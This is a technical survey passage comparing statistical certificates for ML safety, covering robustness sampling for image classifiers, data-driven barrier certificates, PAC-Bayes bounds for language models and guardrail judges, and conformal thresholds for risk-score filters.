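A probability below ε can still be misleading if few images score κ or more, since most of those few could be counterexamples. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to find the values of κ that at least a share p_min of images reach. For those values,

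Pr[distance < ρ, given a score of at least κ] < ε/p_min.

With an ε of 10⁻⁴, a p_min of 0.01 and 99% confidence, N is 989,534, and at most 1% of the images that score κ or more can be less robust than ρ. For a single pair of ρ and κ fixed in advance, direct testing would need 459 images with a high enough score, which takes about 46,000 draws if 1% of images qualify. The larger sample covers every pair at once, so the engineer can draw a curve showing the smallest distance found at or above each score, and read a lower bound for a new image from its score without another local check.

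Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks trained on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). Half had ordinary training, and half had adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered images. The table shows how many runs were consistent with the guarantee on 10,000 new images, and the average time per run.

| Network | Weights | Local check | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
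|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feed-forward | 39,000 | proof | 25 of 25 (8 min) | 25 of 25 (8 min) |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 1.7 million | proof | 15 of 15 (245 min) | 13 of 15 (246 min) |
| MNIST, feed-forward | 39,000 | attack | 25 of 25 (0.2 min) | 19 of 25 (0.3 min) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | attack | 17 of 25 (4.5 min) | 25 of 25 (133 min) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | attack | 25 of 25 (39 min) | 22 of 25 (308 min) |

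In total, 19 of the 230 runs (8%) were not consistent, although the method's intended failure rate is 1%. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of these failures to unrepresentative splits of the data. Leaving out the two worst groups reduces the failures to 5 of 180 runs, but they chose those groups after seeing the results. Part of the excess may also be noise in the evaluation, which takes the worst result over thousands of values of κ. The violations were mostly slight.

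A bigger problem is that Blohm and colleagues did not have 989,534 fresh photographs, so they made the samples by adding random noise to held-out images. For CIFAR-10, they used about 10,000 photographs roughly 99 times each. Strictly, the certificate applies only to noisy copies of those photographs. Blohm and colleagues also prove that if no event's probability differs by more than Λ between the sampled distribution and the real one, the bound becomes (ε+Λ)/(p_min−Λ). Λ is unknown for these experiments, but with the settings above, a value of 0.001 would raise the bound from 1% to 12%, and 0.005 would make it vacuous.

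The certificate is also only as reliable as the local check. The "attack" in the table is a search that alters the image in small steps until the label changes. It may miss a closer image with a different label, so the measured distance can be too large. Blohm interprets the result as robustness against that particular attack, which is fair but much weaker than robustness in general. The "proof" check calculates a distance within which the label can't change. This distance may be too small but never too large. The check is slow, however, and Blohm and colleagues used it only on the MNIST networks, with 31,635 images and a weaker guarantee of 5%. A third tool, an exact solver, was too slow for repeated experiments. Both checks test only whether the label stays the same, so a classifier that is consistently wrong can pass.

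### Fixing the class or fixing the algorithm

A VC bound doesn't require the company to prove anything about its algorithm, whereas compression bounds require a property such as preference, which ordinary training lacks. But the company must fix the class in advance. If engineers look at the plot of scores and distances and then invent a new kind of region that happens to be empty, the certificate doesn't cover it. Unlike the wait-and-judge bound, a VC bound also doesn't get tighter when the sample turns out to be easy.

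When both the VC and compression arguments apply, compression can require considerably fewer samples. Any empty two-threshold region can expand until each of its two edges reaches a sampled point, so at most two points determine its largest version. There are about N² ways to choose the two points and their roles, so by Littlestone and Warmuth's argument, the chance that some empty region has probability ε or more is at most about N²(1−ε)^(N−2). With the settings that gave 989,534 images, this bound requires about 306,000 and still covers every ρ and κ at once.

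## What is gained and lost when several methods certify the same system?

The sample sizes in the earlier examples belong to different tasks, so they don't show which method is cheapest on a given system. Control engineers have made that comparison with *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B of a system's state whose values separate the safe starting states from the unsafe ones along every trajectory. Let a be its highest value on the starting states and u its lowest value on the unsafe states, with a ≤ 0 < u. Suppose that at every step

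B(next state) − B(current state) < (u − a)/T.

Then B stays below a + (u − a) = u for at least T steps, so the system cannot have reached an unsafe state. If a is −1, u is 1 and a robot runs for 100 steps, B may rise by any amount below 0.02 per step. An engineer who knows the robot's equations can try to prove this inequality for all states, but one who has only recorded runs must fit B to them and then argue that the inequality also holds on new runs.

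### Coverage against compression

*Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) compares two such arguments. The first, a coverage-based method that Ameneh Nejati and colleagues published in 2023, fits B to sampled transitions (a state and its successor). It then uses a Lipschitz constant and a lower bound on the probability of every small ball to extend the result to all states. The second, the paper's own method, treats a whole trajectory from a random starting state as one sample. It trains a small neural network to serve as B and uses the size k of the compression set to bound the probability that a new trajectory breaks the inequality.

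The training resembles Pick-to-Learn, except that the compression set grows during a single run of gradient descent. At each step the algorithm reduces the loss on the worst trajectory in the set. It adds another trajectory only if that trajectory's loss is at least as high as the worst one's and its gradient points the opposite way, so that improving one would worsen the other. If B still fails on some sampled trajectories at the end, the algorithm discards the compression set and trains again on the remaining trajectories. Every discarded trajectory counts towards k.

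| System | Coverage-based method | Compression method |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motor, 2 state variables | 257,149 transitions, 307 s: safe from every start, confidence 99% | 1,000 trajectories, 1.4 s: violation probability at most 1%, confidence 99% |
| Test system, 4 state variables | 10¹⁹ transitions: confidence only 10⁻³⁰ | 1,000 trajectories: violation probability at most 2%, confidence 1−10⁻⁵ |

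The coverage-based method is of no practical use on the four-dimensional system. Even with 10¹⁹ transitions, more than anyone could collect, its formula guarantees almost no confidence, because the probability that a sample lands in a given small ball shrinks exponentially with dimension.

The coverage-based certificate guarantees that the motor is safe from every starting state, while the compression certificate allows 1% of starting states to be unsafe without identifying which ones. If 1% is acceptable, the engineer doesn't need a barrier certificate, since 459 random trajectories without a failure establish the same bound.

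The sample counts also use different units, since one method counts trajectories and the other counts transitions. A trajectory of 100 steps, the length in Rickard and colleagues' main benchmark, contains 100 transitions, so 1,000 trajectories contain 100,000 transitions. If the motor's trajectories were that long, counting transitions for both methods would shrink the gap from a factor of 257 to less than three. The compression method still has the advantage of needing neither a Lipschitz constant nor ball probabilities.

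The count of 1,000 doesn't cover the requirement that B have the right sign at every starting state and every unsafe state. Rickard and colleagues check this on a dense set of fixed points, though strictly this step needs a cover or a separate proof. The check takes little compute because it evaluates B without running the system, but the number of points still grows exponentially with dimension.

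### The price of a certificate

Direct testing also bounds the violation probability, so we can measure what is lost by building B as the difference between the two bounds on the same 1,000 trajectories. The table gives both bounds at a confidence of 1−10⁻⁵, averaged over five repetitions. The last two columns come from *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (2025), an earlier version of the paper.

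| System | Certificate, 2026 | Direct test, 2026 | Certificate, 2025 | Direct test, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, always safe | 5.2% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 8 variables, always safe | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 2 variables, sometimes unsafe | 38.8% | 4.2% | 38.7% | 3.8% |

The bound for direct testing is looser in the journal version than in the earlier one because the journal formula divides δ by N to allow for a number of failures unknown in advance. This correction is unnecessary because the system is fixed and a Clopper-Pearson bound already holds whatever the number of failures turns out to be. The older figure of 1.1% is therefore valid, and the gap between the certificate and direct testing is larger than the journal version suggests. The certificate's bound is nearly five times as high as the direct-testing bound on the two-dimensional system and about 1.7 times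 as high on the eight-dimensional one.

The eight-dimensional system got a tighter certificate than the two-dimensional one, and took 0.27 seconds instead of more than two hours. In the two-dimensional system, trajectories head towards the unsafe region before turning away, which makes it hard to find a B that separates them from it. In the eight-dimensional system, the starting and unsafe regions are probably easy to separate. The comparison supports the claim that k depends on the difficulty of the problem rather than the number of state variables, although two systems are a small sample.

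The third system has a larger unsafe region. About 1.1% of new trajectories enter it, so a bound of 38.8% is very loose. With 1,000 samples, that bound corresponds to a k of about 300, although only about 11 of the sampled trajectories should be unsafe. The value of k is much larger because each round of discarding removes the whole compression set, including harmless trajectories, and counts all of it toward the bound.

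Although the bound is higher, the engineer also gets the function B itself. The operator can calculate B while the machine is running, and that run is safe as long as B rises more slowly than the permitted rate. A record of 1,000 safe runs can't provide this check. Rickard and colleagues also hope to use such functions to design controllers in future work.

### Three bounds for the same barrier function

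Wu, Wagner and colleagues applied VC, scenario and Rademacher bounds to one problem. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume that the engineer knows the system's equations but not the distribution of the random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that act on it. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee with both an ε and a δ.) The samples are N recorded disturbances, and B is a polynomial with d coefficients. The sufficient sample sizes are:

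- VC bound: N ≥ (5/ε) · (ln(4/δ) + VC · ln(40/ε)), where the VC dimension is at most d.
- Scenario bound: N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d), as before.
- Rademacher bound: N ≥ (U²/τ²) · (2r + √(2 ln(1/δ)))², where U limits the length of the coefficient vector, r limits the length of the vector of polynomial terms, and τ is the permitted error in an average.

In two dimensions, a polynomial of degree 6 has 28 coefficients. With ε = 0.1 and 99.9% confidence, the scenario bound requires about 700 disturbances and the VC bound about 8,800. The Rademacher bound requires at least 5.2 million with the values used for a predator–prey model, U = 8 and τ = 0.02.

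The scenario bound also gives the strongest guarantee of the three. For each sampled disturbance, the barrier condition must hold at every state in the safe set, and the optimiser can prove this algebraically because the equations are known. The bound therefore holds for all certified states at once and extends to k steps, over which the system stays safe with probability at least (1−ε)^k. The other two bounds cover only a single step from one state chosen in advance.

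With an ε of 0.01, the scenario guarantee falls from 95% after five steps to 37% after a hundred. A bound on whole trajectories, like the one Rickard, Abate and Margellos use, does not fall this way because each sample covers the full run.

The Rademacher method can be useful where the scenario method finds no certificate. The scenario method requires B to satisfy its condition under every sampled disturbance, so one extreme disturbance can rule out every candidate. The Rademacher method uses a different kind of barrier function, which is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and rises by at most λ per step on average. The chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is then at most B(x) + λ. On a model of a jet engine, the scenario method certified no states for any ε up to 0.99. The Rademacher method took 51 seconds and guaranteed a one-step safety probability of 52% on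 average over the safe set. Knowing the disturbance distribution exactly raised this figure only to 53%, so almost all of the guarantee's weakness comes from the barrier function rather than from sampling.

A less cautious certificate can also cover more states. On a two-dimensional example, a method that guards against every possible disturbance certified 45% of the safe set in 4 seconds. The scenario method certified 65% in 463 seconds with an ε of 0.01, and 86% in under 4 seconds with an ε of 0.5. Dimension predicted difficulty poorly, as it did for the neural certificates. The scenario method certified 97% of the safe set in 109 seconds on a six-dimensional system, but certified nothing on a three-dimensional system and a four-dimensional one.

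### How dimension returns through d

The formulas above contain d but not n, yet the engineer usually has to increase d when n grows. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables, 210 in six and about 4.6 million in a hundred. With other families of functions, d can grow much faster.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, drop the assumption that the equations are known. They sample observed transitions from random states in the safe set. They want at least 95% of the states in that set to have at least a 95% chance of remaining safe for one step. A joint violation probability of at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, is enough, because it would be higher if more than 5% of states had more than a 5% chance of failure.

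At a confidence of 1−10⁻⁶, the scenario bound required 15,053 transitions for two state variables, 24,653 for four and 114,253 for seven. The VC bound would require about 127,000 for two variables and 2.5 million for seven. Computation with the scenario bound took at most 2.5 seconds. The barrier functions in these experiments have 2ⁿ coefficients for n state variables, so the scenario bound would require about 840 million transitions for 20 variables, although Wu and colleagues describe the sample size as independent of n.

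Direct testing gives the same guarantee with about 5,500 transitions for any n, provided that none of them leaves the safe set. The barrier function B adds nothing in this method, because Wu and colleagues fix it at a negative constant outside the safe set and allow every coefficient inside to be zero. The function that is zero throughout the safe set therefore meets every constraint if no sampled transition leaves the set, and no choice of coefficients meets them all if one does. The method succeeds exactly when a direct test would find no failures, but it needs extra samples to account for up to 128 unnecessary coefficients. It failed on four of the nine examples, where a direct test could still have reported a failure rate.

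Two variants run the system several times from each sampled state. One again averages over disturbances and gave informative bounds on examples where the simple method failed. On a seven-variable system, it used 28,564 states with 340 disturbances each, or 9.7 million transitions, and took under 18 seconds. All three versions cover only a single step from a state drawn uniformly from the safe set. Wu and colleagues propose applying the guarantee again at each step, but a running system doesn't visit states uniformly and may spend much of its time in the 5% of states that the certificate doesn't cover.

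### Proof by cells against random states

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) compares a full proof with a scenario bound for systems that move continuously under constant random noise. The task is to reach a goal region before entering an unsafe one. Here B must be at least zero everywhere, at most 1 on the starting states and at least b on the unsafe states, and its expected value must fall until the system reaches the goal. Because B is never negative and tends to fall, it has at most a 1/b chance of ever climbing from 1 to b, so setting b to 20 guarantees success with a probability of at least 95%.

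The first method divides the state space into cells and bounds B and its expected change over each whole cell. It trains the network until the bounds satisfy the conditions in every cell, splitting cells where the bounds are too loose and merging cells where the conditions hold with a margin. This gives a proof with no ε or δ, but the method needs the system's equations. The second method first trains the network in the ordinary way. It then freezes every layer except the last, and chooses b and the last layer's weights by solving a scenario program over N random states. Freezing the other layers makes the conditions linear in the remaining variables, as the scenario bound requires.

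The table compares the methods on versions of one noisy system with different numbers of state variables. The scenario runs used a million states and a confidence of 1−10⁻⁹.

| State variables | Cells | Time for proof | Time for scenario program | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 92 s | 0.013% |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min | 93 s | 0.013% |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 min | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 s | 0.0056% |
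| 10 | not attempted | – | 94 s | 0.013% |

With two variables, the proof was faster than sampling and gave a stronger guarantee. An older method that also checks cells ran out of memory with three variables, at 434,186 cells. The proof method can also train a controller together with B, and took about 23 hours to do this for a three-variable model of a tilt-rotor aircraft. The scenario method can't train the two together, because the conditions are no longer linear once the controller is adjustable.

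The scenario runs produced values of b that correspond to success probabilities of 99.7% or more, but these are not certified. The ε in the table limits the share of states where B may break its conditions, whereas Rickard, Abate and Margellos limit the share of trajectories. The argument for 1/b needs the conditions to hold at every state along a trajectory. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and claim the success probability only if the conditions also hold in the violating region, which they describe as very small.

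A violating region with a small probability can still be wide. In ten dimensions, an ε of 0.013% allows the region to be a cube about 40% as wide as the whole domain along every axis, compared with 5% for the starting region. Once a trajectory enters such a cube, the certificate does not guarantee that it will reach the goal.

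## How tight are PAC-Bayes certificates for language models?

A VC bound applies equally to every setting of a network's weights, including settings that training would never reach. A *PAC-Bayes bound* also covers every setting, but it is tighter for models that the company considered likely before it saw the data. David McAllester developed the idea in the late 1990s.

The company starts with a *prior* π, a probability distribution over models that it fixes before drawing the sample. After training it has a *posterior* Q, which can be any distribution over models, including one that puts all its probability on a single model. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far Q departs from π:

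KL(Q‖π) = E over models h from Q [ ln( Q(h)/π(h) ) ].

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that π made unlikely. Let V(h) be the error probability of model h on a new input from P, and V̂(h) its error rate on the N samples. The theorem states that, with confidence 1−δ and for every Q at once,

E[V(h)] ≤ E[V̂(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖π) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ),

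where both averages are over models drawn from Q. A poorly chosen prior makes the bound loose but never false. "Error" can mean any loss between 0 and 1, so the theorem can bound wrong answers or bad predictions as well as unsafe replies.

### From a prior to a file size

If Q is a single model h, the KL divergence is ln(1/π(h)). To get a useful prior over billions of weights, researchers define it using a compression program. Let ℓ(h) be the length in bits of a file from which a fixed program can rebuild h, and set π(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)). These probabilities add up to at most 1 as long as no complete file is the beginning of another (Kraft's inequality). The penalty is then ℓ(h)·ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit, and the bound divides it by N.

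For a model with no errors on the sample, the zero-failure rule is enough to prove a bound of this kind. Instead of dividing δ equally, as in the Bonferroni correction, the company gives each model the share δ·2^(−ℓ), so models with short files get more of it. Solving (1−V)^N = δ·2^(−ℓ) for V shows that every model without errors satisfies

V ≤ (ℓ·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. When a company fine-tunes an existing model, the original weights can be part of the program that rebuilds the file, so only the changes count towards ℓ. The prior must be independent of the N samples, so the original model must not have been trained on them.

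### Next-token prediction

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for small neural networks with many more weights than training examples. The networks were random, with weights drawn from Q. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such bounds for language models, using file size as the penalty.

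They bounded how well a model predicts the next token. The usual measure is bits per token, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, because that probability can be close to zero. To limit it, they mixed each prediction with a small share of uniform guessing over the vocabulary.

The study counted each document as one sample because tokens in the same text depend on one another. There were too few documents to give a useful bound for a model that takes a large file to store, so the study trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in a restricted form with only a small number of adjustable values. The bound came to 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing.

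Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then counted tokens as samples. Their proof uses Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. With 9 billion or even 1.2 trillion samples, they no longer needed special training and could round the weights of existing models to a few bits each. "Top-1 error" in the table is the chance that the model gives the highest probability to an incorrect token.

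| Model | Samples | Bits per token, at most | Top-1 error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary training | documents | 70.8 | 100% |
| GPT-2, restricted training | documents | 12.1 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, weights rounded afterwards | tokens | 7.6 | 74.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 4.3 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 6.4 | 58.3% |

The largest model has a worse bound than the smaller LLaMA2 model because its file is larger. Its 70 billion weights, at 2 bits each, take up 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty on the top-1 error is √(140 × 0.69 / 2,400), or about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 7-billion-weight model.

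Counting tokens also changes what the bound covers, which is now the average loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the sample. Lotfi and colleagues state that the bound does not extend to new contexts. They argue that this average loss is still informative because many different tokens can follow most contexts, and an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. But a user's prompt is nearly always a new context, so the token-level bound comes less close to certifying a chatbot than the document-level bound does.

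Later work shows that larger models need not have looser bounds. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on a fixed number of tokens per weight. As these models grow, the variance of the loss and the damage from rounding both shrink, so the bound improves. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses self-generated training data to encode a model in a much shorter file. Its bounds improve with model size even when the data stay fixed at 2 billion tokens.

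### The compressed model and the original

A bound based on file size applies only to the compressed model, which can perform much worse than a normally trained one. The restricted form of GPT-2 needed 10.5 bits per token on fresh text, compared with 4.35 after ordinary training, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. Rounding does less damage, but a certificate for a rounded LLaMA2 still does not cover the original. A company can avoid this mismatch by deploying the compressed model.

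Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, tried to certify the original network. They divide the input space into 200 regions and add to the training error a term that depends on how the training images are spread over the regions. For 30 image classifiers with up to 645 million weights, they report error bounds of 40 to 56% with randomly placed regions, and tighter bounds with better-placed regions. The true error rates were 12 to 30%.

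This result is doubtful. With random regions, the added term depends on the images and the regions but not on the network, so it is 36.65 percentage points for every network. A program could store the training images with their labels and give a wrong answer for every other image. Its training error would be zero, so the formula would certify an error of at most 36.65%, although the program would be wrong on practically every new image. The theorem covers such a program because it places no restriction on how the model depends on the training data, so it cannot be correct as stated.

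Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, take a safer route through a second, simpler model. If the original model gives a wrong answer, then either the simple model is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

error of the original ≤ error of the simple model + probability that they disagree.

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term, the simple model's error. Estimating the second, the rate at which the two models disagree, requires only fresh unlabeled inputs, because we can compare two answers without knowing which is correct. If a compressed judge errs on at most 17% of replies and the original judge disagrees with it on at most 5%, the original errs on at most 22%. The resulting certificate for the original is never tighter than the one for the simple model, even if the original is far more accurate.

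### Certificates for safety judges

The results most relevant to safety are for language models used as judges. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certified five guardrail models, which classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. The models were two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four benchmarks and computed the certificate from the same examples.

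LoRA, the usual method of fine-tuning with few trainable parameters, freezes the model and adds an adaptor to each weight matrix. The adaptor is the product of two thin matrices, which training adjusts. On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, the LoRA adaptors took up 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Even at 0.8 million bits, a judge that made no errors on the 300,567 training examples would have an error bound of 84%, worse than tossing a coin. LoRA certificates were vacuous for every model on every benchmark.

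Lamb and colleagues therefore used much smaller adaptors, which train one to four numbers per layer. These numbers set the strength of fixed random changes to the layer's weights. After training, they round each number to a few bits. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. Converting the rounded values back also requires a 16-bit scale. A separate scale for every layer would add 512 bits. Their new variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for all layers, which brings the total to 80 bits.

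For their certificates, they use a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem:

V̂·ln(V̂/V) + (1−V̂)·ln((1−V̂)/(1−V)) ≤ [ ℓ·ln 2 + ln((2+√(2N))/δ) ] / N.

The bound is the largest V that satisfies this. Recording the length of an 80-bit file takes another 11 bits, so ℓ is 91 and ℓ·ln 2 is about 63. With no training errors, the left side reduces to −ln(1−V). At 95% confidence, the bound is 8.4% for the smallest benchmark, which has 792 examples, and 0.024% for the largest, which has 300,567.

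Real judges make errors, which widens the gap between the training error and the bound. With a training error of 16%, the same 80 bits give a bound of about 35% at N = 792 and 16.8% at N = 300,567. The table gives the ranges across the five models. The test errors come from separate test sets.

| Benchmark | N | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified error, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
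| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails the certificates are within two percentage points of the test error, so a better theorem could tighten them only slightly. The rest of the certified error is the judges' own error rate, which is higher with the tiny adaptors than with ordinary LoRA on every benchmark.

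Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label (0 or 1). This score matters to a company that blocks replies above a chosen probability. The certified scores were 0.129 to 0.160 on BeaverTails and 0.307 to 0.337 on Egida. The Egida scores are of little use, because a judge that always answers "50%" scores 0.25.

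The best rounding precision depends on N. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best average certificates on the two small benchmarks, where file size affects the certificate more. On the two large ones, 4 bits worked better because the extra errors from coarser rounding outweighed the benefit of a shorter file.

These certificates also depend on several assumptions:

- The replies must keep coming from the same source. For BeaverTails this is Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and the certificate says nothing about how well the judge handles replies from another model.
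- The guardrail models must not have seen the benchmarks in their original training. Lamb and colleagues are not aware that they did, but the benchmarks are public.
- The human labels count as the truth, including any mistakes in them.

The error rate also counts missed dangers and false alarms equally. If 10% of replies are unsafe, a judge that labels every reply safe has an error rate of 10%, well below the best certified bound in the table.

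### Comparison with a held-out test

At the same N, a held-out test gives a much tighter bound. If a judge makes no errors on 792 examples not used in its training, its error rate is at most about 0.4%, compared with 8.4% for the 80-bit adaptor. A held-out test with no errors would need only 34 examples to match the 8.4% bound.

The fair comparison is between a PAC-Bayes bound with all the data used for training and a held-out bound with some examples set aside. Lamb and colleagues made this comparison with different shares of the data held out. When they held out very few examples, PAC-Bayes was tighter by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bound became tighter when they held out about 10% of the data on the two small benchmarks (79 examples for Egida) and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

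Even this comparison favours PAC-Bayes, because it uses only small adaptors, while a held-out test works for an adaptor of any size. With ordinary LoRA, Qwen3Guard 0.6B made errors on 8.7% of the 196 Egida test examples. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound of about 15% on its true error rate, after a Bonferroni correction for choosing the best of six LoRA settings. The small adaptor for the same model had a test error of 16.8% and a PAC-Bayes certificate of 36.7%. A company that keeps 196 examples for testing can therefore use a judge with about half the error rate and certify a bound less than half as high.

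Foong (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, under conditions chosen to suit PAC-Bayes. The study used artificial one-dimensional tasks with data sets as small as 30 points, and optimised both the prior and the form of the bound by computer search. The resulting bounds were competitive with a common held-out bound, but the sharpest held-out bounds gave better guarantees.

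In return, PAC-Bayes lets engineers train on every labelled example, which matters when experts have to write the labels. Unlike with a held-out test, they can also read every failure and retrain as often as they like, and the certificate stays valid as long as the final adaptor fits in a short file. Choosing among a thousand settings after seeing the results adds only 10 bits to the file.

Lamb and colleagues think certificates are also useful for learning which kinds of adaptation generalise well. They found that adaptors with smaller files had tighter certificates in 39 of 40 comparisons, whatever the size of the underlying model. This is mostly to be expected because file size is part of the formula, and a tighter certificate need not mean a better judge. For Llama Guard 3 1B on Egida, the adaptor with the tightest certificate (39%) had a test error of 20.4%. The adaptor with the lowest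 error on held-out examples had a test error of 16.8%, despite a much looser certificate (57%).

### Learned prompts

A company can also adapt a model without changing its weights, by searching for a better instruction to put in front of each input. The decision is then a short text, and its prior π can be the probability that a language model would write it. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) introduced this method for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. With large data sets, the bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

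In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) computed PAC-Bayes bounds for prompts using a few hundred examples. The prompts asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. To make the prior more informative, they first told the language model what the prompt was for. They then searched automatically for the prompt with the lowest bound at 90% confidence.

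The best result was the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a certified error of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. The prior gave this prompt a probability of e^(−17.4), which is equivalent to 25 bits. Searching only for accuracy produced a long prompt equivalent to 120 bits. Its training error was lower (8.7% instead of 13.1%), but its test error was 14.1% and its bound was vacuous. Madras and colleagues point out that the differences in test error are within the margin of uncertainty.

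The paper describes its 46.8% error bound as a promising step that is not yet low enough to be useful. That seems right, since a coin toss has an error rate of 50%. The paper gives the sample size as 160, but its formula produces this bound only with about 250 examples. If someone had written the prompt in advance and it had made the same share of errors on 160 examples, direct testing would have certified an error bound of about 17%.

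Another prior was based on prompts that had worked well in an earlier run on the same task. It gave the lowest test error, 10.4%, and a bound of 69.5%. Such a prior is valid only if the examples used to build it are separate from those used to compute the bound.

### From accuracy to safe behaviour

None of these certificates bounds how often a chatbot gives dangerous replies. A bound on token loss shows that a model predicts text well, even if that text includes instructions for making a weapon. A bound on prompt accuracy applies to a classification task with known answers.

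A judge's certificate comes closer. If the judge blocks every reply it considers unsafe, an unsafe reply reaches the user only when the judge makes an error, so the filtered system's violation probability is no higher than the judge's error rate. With the best BeaverTails certificate, the limit for Alpaca-7B's replies is 16.9%, far above the ε of 0.001 in the earlier examples. This limit is also no help for a chatbot whose unfiltered replies are unsafe less than 16.9% of the time.

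Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do bound a model's own output, though for correctness and not for safety. They fine-tuned language models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The difficulty for the theory is that a model's reply is random, and the probabilities change with its weights. They solve this by drawing the random numbers first. At each step, the model adds a random number to the score of every token and picks the highest total, which gives each token exactly its usual probability. The reply is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights, and the standard proof applies. With r replies to each of N prompts and confidence 1−δ,

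true accuracy ≥ sample accuracy − (1 + 1/√r) · √( (ℓ·ln 2 + 2·ln ℓ + ln(2/δ)) / 2N ).

The method keeps ℓ small by training a large adaptor with rewards, training a tiny one to imitate it, and rounding the result. The tiny adaptors kept 84 to 97% of the performance of standard LoRA, and their files were on average 14,796 times smaller. The certified accuracy was within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy and 9 to 51% above that of the model before fine-tuning.

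The theorem holds for any bounded reward, so a company could replace "correct" with "safe according to the judge" and obtain a bound on the violation probability V for prompts from P, but it would need a large sample. Suppose the company makes its chatbot safer with an 80-bit adaptor, and the chatbot then gives no unsafe reply to any training prompt. By the sharper formula, certifying an ε of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 72,000 prompts, whereas testing the finished chatbot directly takes 2,995 fresh ones. Eighty bits may well be too few to remove nearly all unsafe behaviour from a chatbot, since the judges with adaptors of about this size still made errors on at least one example in eight.

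## Can a small component be certified in place of the whole model?

Even an 80-bit adaptor changes weights throughout a judge. A company can instead leave the weights unchanged and use the data only to choose something simpler, such as a threshold, one of a few settings or a table of permitted actions. The number of samples needed then depends on the complexity of that choice, not on the number of weights in the model.

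### One threshold on a risk score

Take again the filter that blocks every reply with a risk score of t or more. The company wants it to miss at most a share α of unsafe replies. It collects N unsafe replies from the frozen chatbot and sorts their risk scores. Then one more unsafe reply arrives. If all N+1 replies are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the N+1 places in the ranking. With t at the j-th lowest of the N scores, the new reply gets through only if it takes one of the lowest j places, so

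Pr[a new unsafe reply gets through] ≤ j/(N+1).

The company can therefore use any j up to α(N+1). Since j has to be at least 1, it needs N ≥ 1/α − 1 unsafe replies, whatever the size of the model. That is 99 replies for α = 1% and 999 for α = 0.1%.

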